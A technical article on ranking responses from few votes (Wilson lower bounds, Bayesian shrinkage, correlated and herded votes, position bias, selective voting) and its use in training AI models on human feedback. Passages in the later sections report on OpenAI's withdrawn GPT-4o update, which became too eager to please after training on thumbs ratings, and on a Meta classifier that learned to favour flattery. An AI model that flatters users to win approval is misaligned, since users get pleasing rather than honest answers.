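# Ranking responses from few votes: Wilson bounds, Bayesian averages and empirical Bayes in AI feedback data

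## Why averages of few votes mislead, and where AI training meets the problem

Websites use votes to put the best-liked comments, products or answers first. Companies that train language models collect people's judgements of the models' responses and train on the ones people preferred. In both cases the feedback is often sparse, with only a few votes, often fewer than ten, for each item or pair of items. An average of two or three votes is a poor guide to what a larger crowd would think. Statisticians have several ways to correct for this. The Wilson lower bound ranks an item by a cautious estimate made from its own votes, while Bayesian averages and empirical Bayes models pull items with few votes toward a general average.

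All of these corrections separate the votes an item happened to get from its approval rate, the share of all possible voters who would vote for it. The usual symbol is p, and nobody observes it directly. The standard model treats each vote as an independent draw, in favour with probability p and against with probability 1 − p, like tosses of a weighted coin. The number of favourable votes k among n votes then follows the binomial distribution:

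P(k out of n) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k favourable votes among n. Over repeated samples of n votes, the raw average k/n has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). For an approval rate of 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.26 with three votes and 0.05 with a hundred.

### What chance does to a sorted list

Suppose that 1,000 responses all have a true approval rate of 0.7 and that each gets three votes. The chance of three favourable votes is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so about 343 of the responses get a perfect score. About 441 get two favourable votes, 189 get one, and 27 get none. The averages therefore range from 0 to 1, although they differ only by chance. With ten votes each, only about 28 responses would have a perfect score. With a hundred each, almost certainly none would.

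The damage is worse when some items have many more votes than others. If the list also included fifty better responses, each with a true approval rate of 0.9 and a hundred votes, the chance that a given one had no votes against it would be about 1 in 38,000. All fifty would therefore very likely rank below the 343 lucky ones, whose true rate is lower. Extreme averages come mostly from items with few votes, so sorting by average tends to put those items at the top and bottom of the list. The bottom matters too if it supplies the bad examples for training.

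Miller's *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (2009), a well-known statement of the problem for programmers, criticises two scores that websites were using at the time. One is net votes, the favourable minus the unfavourable. An item with 600 votes for and 400 against has 60% approval and a net score of 200. An item with 5,500 for and 4,500 against has only 55% approval but ranks higher, with a net score of 1,000. This happens because net votes measure exposure as well as popularity. The expected net score is n(2p − 1), where n is the number of votes and p is the share of voters who like the item, so it grows with n whenever p is more than half.

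Dividing by the number of votes removes the effect of audience size but lets items with few votes rank too high. Miller compares an item with two votes for and none against to one with 100 for and one against. The plain average gives the first 100% and the second 99%, although the second has about fifty times as many votes. He proposes ranking by the Wilson lower bound instead.

### Priors and shrinkage

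The other family of corrections starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each approval rate is before anyone looks at an item's votes. Combining the prior with those votes gives the posterior, an updated distribution for that item's approval rate. In *Bayesian Average Ratings*, Miller (2012) explains that a whole distribution is needed because believing there is an even chance that 10% of people or fewer like an item is quite different from being certain that exactly 10% do. He calls the starting belief "completely made-up" and relies on incoming votes to make it more precise.

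Two numbers are often enough to describe a prior. The prior mean, μ, is the rate toward which it pulls estimates, and the prior strength, m, is the number of imaginary votes it adds. With μ = 0.7 and m = 10, every item gets seven imaginary votes for and three against. The item with two real votes, both favourable, then has nine favourable votes out of twelve, or 75%. The item with 100 for and one against has 107 out of 111, or 96%, so it now ranks higher, as it should. This movement toward the prior mean is called shrinkage. It lowered the first item's rate by 25 percentage points and the second's by fewer than three, because the ten imaginary votes make up most of the first item's total but only a small part of the second's.

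How strong the prior should be depends on how much true approval rates differ between responses. In the example of the 1,000 identical responses, the best estimate for each is 70% regardless of its three votes, so the prior should be infinitely strong. If true rates were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, three favourable votes would be decent evidence of a good response. An item's own three votes aren't enough to determine which situation applies, so someone has to choose μ and m or estimate them from other items. That choice determines how much weight feedback with few votes gets.

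Five responses to one question, with invented vote counts, make a convenient test case:

| Response | Votes for | Votes against | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| C | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| D | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| E | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The raw average ties A with B, though B has three times as many votes. It cannot rank E, and it puts D last among the other four, although D is the only one with enough votes for a reliable estimate. The right order is less obvious. D's approval rate is probably close to 85%, while B's could easily be 95% or 60%, so ranking one above the other requires some assumption about which rates are more likely for B.

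### Where AI feedback comes in small counts

Public forums are the largest free source of votes on written answers. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected as many posts, replies and votes as they could from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to train models of human preference. Most posts had only one reply. Most replies had fewer than ten upvotes, and many had none, which puts them close to response E. The team had to discard a significant portion of the data because a lone reply can't be compared with another and two replies with equal votes can't be ranked. About 15 million usable pairs remained.

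Chat products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, but few users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that users gave a heart, the "Love" reaction, to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. The model also usually writes each response for one person, so a response seldom gets a second vote however many people use the product.

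Some researchers look for feedback in what users type next. *WildReward* (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from real chatbot conversations. About 82% carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Nam and colleagues also found more negative than positive feedback among the Google developers, with about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. That is more than ten times as much feedback as the thumbs gave, but still at most one judgement per response.

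Sparse votes can still be useful for training. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart, using a million examples in which they had raised the share of hearts to 10%. They then averaged the model's predictions over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot. Those averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. Luck in individual votes largely cancels when a model learns from a million examples and its scores are averaged over thousands of responses, but not when someone is deciding which of two particular responses is better.

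Companies use such signals in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and judged that the ratings had probably contributed. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the problem was what users reward.

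Star ratings are less common in this work, but they raise the same issue. Miller (2014), in *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, begins by observing that an item with one perfect rating probably does not belong at the top of a list. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human judgements, describes a simple way to turn ratings from 1 to 5 into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If each rating comes from a single person, the highest-rated response may be the one with the most generous rater.

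Paid annotators give more votes per item, though not many more. Evaluation data usually has three to five votes per item, according to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. The preference datasets used to train language models have similar numbers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses two of them, MultiPref, with four annotators for each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses four datasets, one of which originally had a single labeler for most comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five people about each of about 40,000 pairs, then kept the three answers that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. After this filtering, the three votes are no longer independent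 draws, and their agreement overstates how much the original annotators agreed.

Suppose that 70% of all possible annotators would prefer response 1 to response 2. Under the binomial model, a single annotator picks the less popular response 30% of the time, a majority of three picks it 22% of the time, and a majority of five 16%. If opinion divides 60 to 40 instead, a majority of three picks the less popular response 35% of the time.

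Whether an organisation should pay for more votes depends on what it wants to know. Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one of them deliberately made worse. On 350 conversations rated for safety by the same 123 people, the smallest budgets that reliably distinguished the models used 40 or 100 ratings per conversation. On a set of comments rated for toxicity, one rating per comment was sometimes enough, depending on the measure. They recommend that dataset builders seriously consider using more annotators per item. Even where one vote per item is enough to compare two models, the score of each individual item remains very uncertain.

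The last common form of feedback is the head-to-head choice, in which a user sees two responses and picks one. ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose this way, and the public site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models from such choices and also lets users declare a tie. Lambert reproduces a pair he saw in ChatGPT whose responses were so similar in content that choosing between them was hard. Another user rarely sees the same two responses, so a typical pair has one vote.

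### From votes to a trained model

Most of this feedback reaches a language model as preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. A reward model, usually a language model altered to put out a single number, gives each response a score, r. The difference between the two scores is the reward margin, and under the Bradley-Terry model it alone determines the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

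P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A margin of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It scores a response by dividing its probability under the model being trained by its probability under the starting model, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. Training then adjusts the language model itself to minimise the same loss.

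The usual form of this loss does not use vote counts. The label records which response won, and the loss sets a target probability of 1 for the winner of every pair. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give an example from a forum thread about cutting the sugar in recipes, where four comments had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. The comments with 15 and 14 votes make almost the same point, that the writer cuts the sugar by up to half and likes to taste something else. Standard training still treats the 15-vote comment as the certain winner of that pair, just as it does the 101-vote comment when paired with the 9-vote one. Yet the label for the 15-vote and 14-vote pair would have flipped if a single voter had switched between them, while one switched vote would not have changed the label for the other pair.

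## Check how the votes were produced

The Wilson lower bound, Bayesian averages and empirical Bayes models all use the counts k and n to correct for chance. They assume that people voted independently, so that twenty votes are twenty separate pieces of evidence; that the site kept the number of voters as well as a score; and that the voters resemble the people whose opinion matters. Votes from real websites and chatbots often break all three assumptions, and you usually can't tell from k and n.

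### Voters who follow earlier votes

The best-known evidence that early votes sway later ones is a randomized experiment that Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published in *Science* in 2013. They ran it for five months on a news site resembling Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 randomly chosen comments received an artificial upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received a downvote, and 95,290 received no artificial vote. Users then cast 308,515 votes on them. Choosing the comments at random let the researchers separate the effect of an early vote from the quality of the comment.

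The single upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote up and raised the average final score by 25%, according to MIT News. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that comments that received it were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, when the site's mean was 1.9. The artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but even more upvotes from people who apparently thought them unfair, so they had no lasting effect on average. Herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the upvote did not seem to attract a different kind of voter. The same groups of users voted up more often, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

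Results on Reddit were different. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly assigned 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with about a third of each left alone, and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but did not reliably raise that of comments. A downvote lowered the score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, and later voters did not correct for it as they had in the Muchnik team's experiment. A few viral items dominate these averages, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact percentages. The results likely differ in part because the earlier site sorted comments by time, while Reddit sorts by score, so an early downvote also moves a comment out of sight. In both experiments, though, one arbitrary vote changed how later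 users voted.

Herding is hard to spot in finished counts. On a hypothetical site, voters ignore quality: the first vote on every item is a coin toss, and each later voter approves with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k of the n earlier votes were favourable. After one upvote the next voter approves with probability 2/3, and after three in a row with probability 4/5. Once every item has ten votes, each total from 0 to 10 is equally common. Independent voters would produce the same distribution of totals on a site where true approval rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The order of the votes doesn't help either, because the two processes give every sequence of votes the same probability. Anyone who fitted a prior to the herded votes would conclude that the items differ enormously and that three votes are decent evidence of quality, although these votes carry no information about it.

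Telling the two apart requires an intervention such as Muchnik's random votes, or a period in which voters can't see the score. Since 2013 Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time. Visible scores can't cause herding during that time, although the order of the comments may still influence votes.

### The effective number of votes

When votes on the same item are correlated, n votes carry less information than n independent ones. Suppose that every vote on an item has variance p(1 − p), and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average then has n terms from single votes and n(n − 1) terms from pairs. The appendix to *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds them up:

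Var(k/n) = [n · p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) · r · p(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Independent votes would give p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent votes whose average would be just as variable:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, twenty votes are worth 20/2.9, or about 7. However many people vote, n_eff can't exceed 1/r, which here is 10. For the four responses with votes in the running example, the discount looks like this:

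| Response | Votes | Effective votes, r = 0.1 | Effective votes, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| C | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| D | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

D has ten times as many votes as C, but with r = 0.1 it has less than twice as much evidence. The discount works by multiplying both of an item's counts by n_eff/n before any correction, so D's 85 votes for and 15 against become about 7.8 and 1.4. In a model with a prior, this has the same effect on the estimated rate as keeping the raw votes and multiplying the prior strength by 1 + (n − 1)r. For an item with twenty votes and r = 0.1, a prior of ten imaginary votes would become 29.

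A correlation of 0.4 is realistic when language models vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to classify 1,000 sentence pairs that had each been labeled by 100 people. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with independent judges of the same ability predicted about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

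Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge each of 250 answers ten times under three prompts. On the 150 answers from the easier half of their benchmark, ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical model that assumed independence gave 95% intervals for how often the judges accepted wrong answers, but across 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, none of the intervals contained the rate computed from human labels.

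r is hard to estimate when the voters are people. Two voters may agree because a response is good, and that agreement is informative. Only agreement that the response's quality doesn't explain should count against the votes. Zhang and Martinez could separate the two kinds of agreement because each answer in their data was right or wrong. Approval has no answer key, but a researcher can show the same response to several separate groups, each with its own running score. If the approval rate is 0.7 and each group has twenty voters, independent votes would give the groups' averages a standard deviation of 0.10. A standard deviation of 0.17 would mean that r is about 0.1.

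The formula deals only with spread and assumes that the average is still centred on p, but the artificial upvotes in Muchnik's experiment pushed scores upward. Discounting the votes would increase the uncertainty around the average without correcting this upward bias.

### Place on the page

Answers that appear near the top of a page or arrive early get more readers. The extra readership alone distorts net votes but not the average vote, as long as the extra readers resemble the others. The average is also distorted when a high position itself makes readers more likely to upvote.

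Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, measured how much an answer's position affects its votes. They showed paid participants two candidate answers, in random order, to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. People chose the upper answer 52% of the time, and 59% of the time when a label falsely described it as the more popular one. Using a model, the team attributes this to voters who choose the top answer whatever it is. Excluding people who guess at random, such voters made up about 5% of participants without the label and 21% with it.

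That is enough to keep the worse of two answers on top. Let b be the share of voters who always take the top answer, and s the share of the others who prefer the better one. While the better answer is in the lower position, it receives (1 − b)s of the votes. It can overtake only if that is more than half, which requires

s > 1 / (2(1 − b))

With b = 0.2, the threshold is 62.5%. If 60% of unbiased voters prefer the better answer, it gets 48% of the votes when ranked below the other answer and 68% when ranked above it, so whichever answer gains an early lead will tend to keep it. In simulations by Burghardt and colleagues, the worse answer could still be first after 20,000 votes. A confidence interval for its 52% share would then run from about 51.3% to 52.7%, entirely above 50%, so a statistical correction would still rank it first. The same threshold may explain why, in a music site experiment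 they describe, sorting by popularity usually placed the best and worst songs correctly but songs of middling quality ended up almost anywhere.

Burghardt and colleagues propose weighting each vote by the answer's position when the vote was cast. In their simulations this often beat sorting by popularity, but only after 20 to 50 votes, which sparse feedback doesn't have. Their simpler suggestions suit sparse feedback better: putting items with few votes in random order, or hiding their popularity until more votes arrive. Neither is possible with votes already collected, but people can compare posting times to check whether earlier answers have higher scores. Stanford's preference dataset from Reddit guards against this effect by keeping a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later.

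Some ranking formulas deliberately reward exposure. Cao (2018), in *Improved Online Wilson Score Interval Method for Community Answer Quality Ranking*, argues that the Wilson score ranks controversial answers too low even when many readers find them useful. Cao therefore averages it with a "spotlight index", the answer's votes divided by those of the most-voted answer to the same question. With equal weights, an answer with 100 votes split 50 to 50 would gain 45 points out of 100 over response C from the index alone. This may suit a website that wants its most discussed answers near the top, but a model trained on these rankings would learn to imitate responses that had been easy to find.

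### Counts lost in a net score

A net score of 5 may come from five votes for and none against, or from 105 for and 100 against. If n people voted and the net score is s, then k = (n + s)/2, so the same score fits many approval rates:

| Net score | Votes for | Votes against | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| 5 | 105 | 100 | 51% |

None of the corrections can be calculated from net scores alone. They need separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, because a net score of 0 may mean either that nobody voted or that opinion split evenly. Reddit's data has had this problem for years. Glenski and Weninger report that during their experiment the site deliberately distorted the upvote and downvote totals on posts to confuse spammers, but kept the net scores accurate. Reddit removed the separate totals in July 2014.

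If a site also publishes the percentage of upvotes, q, then n = s/(2q − 1). Rounding makes this calculation much less precise for divisive items. A score of 5 with "51% upvoted" could come from about 170 to 500 votes. Without the percentage, an analyst could also put a prior on the number of voters, but that prior would largely determine the estimated approval rate.

### People who see a response and do not vote

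The few chatbot users who press the thumbs buttons are not typical. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *DRIFT* that they often hold extreme opinions. Similarly, shopping sites get many five-star reviews and few in the middle. Aral describes a small test in which other researchers had 66 students rate a music CD chosen at random from Amazon. The students' ratings formed a bell curve, while the CD's Amazon ratings were mostly five stars. The obvious explanation is that people choose what to buy and review, but Aral points out that the students, unlike Amazon's customers, also hadn't seen any earlier ratings.

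The effect of silence is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share a of satisfied users vote, and a share d of dissatisfied ones. The approval rate among voters is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)d)

If 70% of users like a response, but only 1% of them vote while 3% of the others do, the recorded approval is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or 44%. More traffic makes this estimate more precise but doesn't move it toward 70%. Groups of users who seldom vote likewise have little effect on the average.

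The recorded odds of approval equal the true odds multiplied by a/d. If that ratio is the same for every response, the recorded rates are all wrong but still rank the responses correctly. If it varies, the order can be wrong too. A response with 60% approval whose satisfied and dissatisfied users vote equally often would have a recorded rate of 60%. It would rank above the response in the example, which has a recorded rate of 44%, even though more people like the one in the example.

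### Thumbs in a working product

Meta ran into this problem with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind them. The team trained classifiers to predict users' reactions to a message, including thumbs-ups, and considered using the predictions as rewards. They found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly with what people were doing, for example between romantic role-play and generating images. A classifier could therefore predict reactions well from the activity alone, regardless of how good the response was.

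Timing also distorted the thumbs ratings. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rewarded the concrete answer that came later, so the classifier learned to favour long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the classifier learned to favour flattery. The classifier also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. Anyone with the conversation logs can look for these faults by comparing thumbs rates across activities, positions in the conversation and types of message. Nie and colleagues still used the thumbs-up classifier to help rank candidate responses for training data, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

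Ordinary disagreement did much less harm in the same project. Three annotators compared each response pair. The team then trained one reward model on only the unanimous pairs and another on all pairs, using one randomly chosen label for each. Both models were right on about 71% of unanimous test pairs, compared with 67% for an untrained baseline. The unanimous training set was smaller, which may have offset its cleaner labels. Still, random mistakes partly cancel over many examples, unlike a habit of rewarding goodbyes, which consistently favors the same kind of response.

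OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how such a bias can get past testing. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's tendency to please users. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and got good results on measures such as thumbs ratings, choices between paired responses and how much people used the product. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user measures and released the update. Those measures came partly from the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please voters would be expected to do well on them. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term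 feedback".

### What a prior cannot repair

A prior makes estimates from few votes less extreme, and a stronger one can allow for correlated votes, but it can't correct votes that are biased in one direction. Suppose the prior for the response that 70% of users like and 44% of voters approve happens to be exactly right, with a mean of 0.7 and a strength of ten votes. With seven votes for and nine against, the estimate is 14/26, or 54%. With 700 for and 900 against, it falls to 44%. A prior fitted to the same thumbs votes would also be wrong, because its mean would have the same bias.

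Correcting the votes requires other data. If OpenAI or Meta asked a hundred randomly chosen users about that response and all of them answered, the result would fall within about nine points of 70% in 95% of such surveys. The 1,600 volunteered votes miss by 26 points. The survey would also give an estimate of a/d, which is the odds among volunteers (7 to 9) divided by the odds in the survey (about 7 to 3). Dividing the recorded odds of similar responses by this ratio, here one third, would correct them too. Nie and colleagues' findings suggest that the ratio would not be the same for image generation and role-play, so each kind of use would need its own survey.

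## Compute the Wilson lower bound

The simplest correction for a small sample uses only an item's counts of votes for and against. *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927) describes how to find a range of plausible values for an unknown proportion, such as an item's approval rate. When an item has few votes, the range is wide and its lower end is far below the observed average. Sorting by the lower end therefore ranks each item by an approval rate that its votes support fairly well.

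### From a test to a score

Write p̂ for the observed share of favourable votes, k/n. If p were the true approval rate, then with enough votes p̂ would roughly follow a normal curve around p, with the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n) given earlier. A normal variable lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean only 5% of the time. A standard test therefore rejects p as implausible when p̂ is further away than that. The Wilson interval contains every p that the test does not reject, which means every p for which

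|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Response B from the running example has three votes for and none against, so p̂ = 1. If its true rate were 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.289 and p̂ would be 1.73 standard deviations away, so 0.5 stays in. If the rate were 0.4, p̂ would be 2.12 standard deviations away, so 0.4 is out. The lower end of the interval is somewhere between the two. To find it, square both sides and look for the values of p at which they are equal:

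(p̂ − p)² = z² · p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic equation:

(1 + z²/n) · p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) · p + p̂² = 0

Its smaller root is the Wilson lower bound:

L = [p̂ + z²/(2n) − z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Changing the minus sign before the square root to a plus gives the upper bound. When every vote is favourable, the lower bound simplifies to n/(n + z²), which for B is 3/6.84, or 0.438.

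Most introductory textbooks give the Wald interval, p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) explains that it comes from a similar test, except that the standard deviation uses the observed share instead of the rate under test. That change makes the interval unreliable for small samples. After three votes, all favourable, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has zero width at 100%. CHANCE's *Confidence Interval for a Binomial p* (2024) recommends teaching Wilson's interval instead, but reports that some statisticians still think the Wald interval is worth teaching, at least for large samples.

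For the five responses, the two methods give these results at z = 1.96:

| Response | Votes | Wald lower end | Wilson lower bound | Wilson centre | Wilson upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 85–15 | 0.780 | 0.767 | 0.837 | 0.907 |
| C | 9–1 | 0.714 | 0.596 | 0.789 | 0.982 |
| B | 3–0 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.719 | 1 |
| A | 1–0 | 1 | 0.207 | 0.603 | 1 |
| E | 0–0 | undefined | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Wald lower bound ties A and B for first place, as the raw average did. The Wilson lower bound gives the order D, C, B, A, E. The two methods give nearly the same bound for D, which has a hundred votes.

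If votes on the same item have a correlation of 0.1, the effective counts from the previous section can replace the raw ones. D's lower bound then falls to 0.527 and C's to 0.473, so D's lead shrinks from 17 percentage points to about five.

### The choice of z

A larger z makes the score more cautious, and items with few votes lose the most:

| Response | z = 0.5 | z = 1 | z = 1.28 | z = 1.96 | z = 2.58 |
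|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.799 | 0.767 | 0.736 |
| C | 0.842 | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.596 | 0.492 |
| B | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.646 | 0.438 | 0.311 |
| A | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.207 | 0.131 |

At z = 0.5, B comes first and D third. The order of these four stays the same from z = 1 upward, though B and C are nearly tied at z = 1.

Websites have not agreed on a value of z. Miller suggests 1.96. The programmer amix (2013) posted a rewritten copy of Reddit's sorting code with z = 1, and amix (2016), in *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)*, posted another with z of about 1.28. Reddit apparently changed the value in between, which can change the order of comments on a page. At z = 1, a comment with 75 votes for and 25 against scores 0.70 and ranks below a comment with three votes for and none against, which scores 0.75. At z = 1.28, the first comment scores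 0.69 and ranks above the second, which scores 0.65.

Confidence levels are a confusing way to choose z, partly because they can describe either an interval or a lower bound. A 95% interval uses z = 1.96 and leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its lower end alone is a 97.5% bound. A 95% lower bound uses z = 1.645. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) reprinted an early version of Miller's code whose instructions made this distinction correctly, but his current instructions give z = 1.96 for a 95% chance. The percentages are also rough when votes are few, because they rely on the normal curve. If B's true rate were exactly its bound of 0.438, it would get three favourable votes out of three 8.4% of the time, rather than the nominal 2.5%.

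When z is very large, the score can again rank an item with many votes above one with higher approval, which is a problem it was meant to solve. As z grows, the order approaches that of k²/n, the number of favourable votes multiplied by the approval share. Miller's two items, one with 60% approval from 1,000 votes and one with 55% from 10,000, score 0.569 and 0.540 at z = 1.96. At z = 5 they score 0.521 and 0.525, so the item with lower approval ranks first, as it did under net votes. Cao, who wanted much-discussed answers to rank higher, tested values of z up to 25.

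### A pull toward one half

The formula has no visible prior, but its interval is not centred on the observed share. Its centre is

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

The centre of the Wilson interval is the share an item would have after receiving z² extra votes, half for and half against. At z = 1.96, that is about 3.84 extra votes, or 1.92 on each side. These votes act as a prior with mean μ = 0.5 and strength m = 3.84. They move A's share from 100% to 60%, but D's only from 85% to 84%.

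The subtraction then lowers the score further. For an item with only favourable votes, the two steps together have the same effect as adding 3.84 unfavourable votes. B has three favourable votes, so its bound is 3/6.84.

One half appears because the test uses p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5, so rates near the middle are harder to rule out than rates near the ends. It is not an estimate of typical approval. On a site where most answers have 90% approval, the imaginary votes make the centre much too low, and on one where most have 10%, they make it too high. Raising z to be more cautious also increases the number of imaginary votes, from 1 at z = 1 to 6.7 at z = 2.58.

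Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, turned the Wilson interval's hidden votes into a rule students can remember. Since 1.96² is almost 4, they add two favourable and two unfavourable votes, then use the ordinary Wald formula. The new share, (k + 2)/(n + 4), matches the estimate from a prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.224. Wilson had mentioned the same share in 1927, so Agresti and Coull proposed naming it after him.

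Their rule gives 0.765 for D, 0.571 for C, 0.380 for B and 0.171 for A. The order is the same as with Wilson's bound, but the scores are slightly lower because, as Brown and colleagues point out, the simplified interval always contains Wilson's. They recommend the simplified interval for samples above 40, where the methods hardly differ and it is easier to use. For samples of 40 or fewer, a range that easily covers sparse feedback, they prefer Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian one that starts from half an imaginary vote on each side.

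The simplified rule also works poorly at the bottom of a list. With no votes in favor, an item with one vote against it scores −0.029, while an item with a hundred votes against it scores −0.007. An approval rate can't be negative, and the item with a hundred votes against it should score lower than the item with one.

### Items with no favourable votes

Wilson's lower bound never goes below zero, but it also gives those two items the same score. With no favourable votes, the square root cancels the rest of the numerator, so the bound is 0 for any number of unfavourable votes. Only the upper bound differs. It equals z²/(n + z²), which is 0.79 after one unfavourable vote and 0.04 after a hundred.

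Response E, which has no votes, also gets 0. Both Miller's code and Reddit's return this value directly, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. The value is consistent with the derivation, because with no votes the test cannot reject any rate and the interval runs from 0 to 1. But it ranks an untested response level with one that a hundred people rejected, and below one with a single vote for and a hundred against, which scores 0.002.

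This may be tolerable at the top of a web page, where the aim is to show readers something good, but it is a bad way to find poor responses for training a model. Many of the forum replies collected for *WorldPM* had no upvotes at all, and sorting by the lower bound would mix the unread ones with the disliked ones. Sorting by the upper bound, lowest first, finds responses that are probably bad. The one with a hundred votes against has an upper bound of 0.04, while E has an upper bound of 1.

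When LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, adopted Reddit's comment sorting, a reader asked in the announcement thread, *New best comment sorting system*, why comments with net scores of −5 or less sometimes ranked above comments with scores near zero, and whether that was a bug. Correct code can produce this order. A comment with five votes for and ten against has a net score of −5 and a bound of 0.15. A comment with one vote each way has a net score of 0 but a bound of 0.09, because two votes leave a much wider interval.

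The special cases are useful for checking code. An item with only favourable votes should score n/(n + z²), and an item with no favourable votes should score 0. The 2013 copy of Reddit's code that amix posted fails both checks because a misplaced bracket applies the square root to the whole numerator. At z = 1, it scores three favourable votes 0.80 instead of 0.75, and a single unfavourable vote 0.25 instead of 0. The 2016 copy has the right formula, but a commenter warned that Python 2 would round some of its fractions down to whole numbers.

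### How websites came to use it

Miller proposed sorting by the lower end of Wilson's interval in February 2009, when the interval was more than eighty years old. He had first used the method on a website that generated jokes about one of his professors in the style of "Chuck Norris facts". Also in February 2009, Mike Schiraldi of Reddit emailed Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about another way to sort. Reddit tested the method for about six months and introduced it that autumn as the "best" order for comments.

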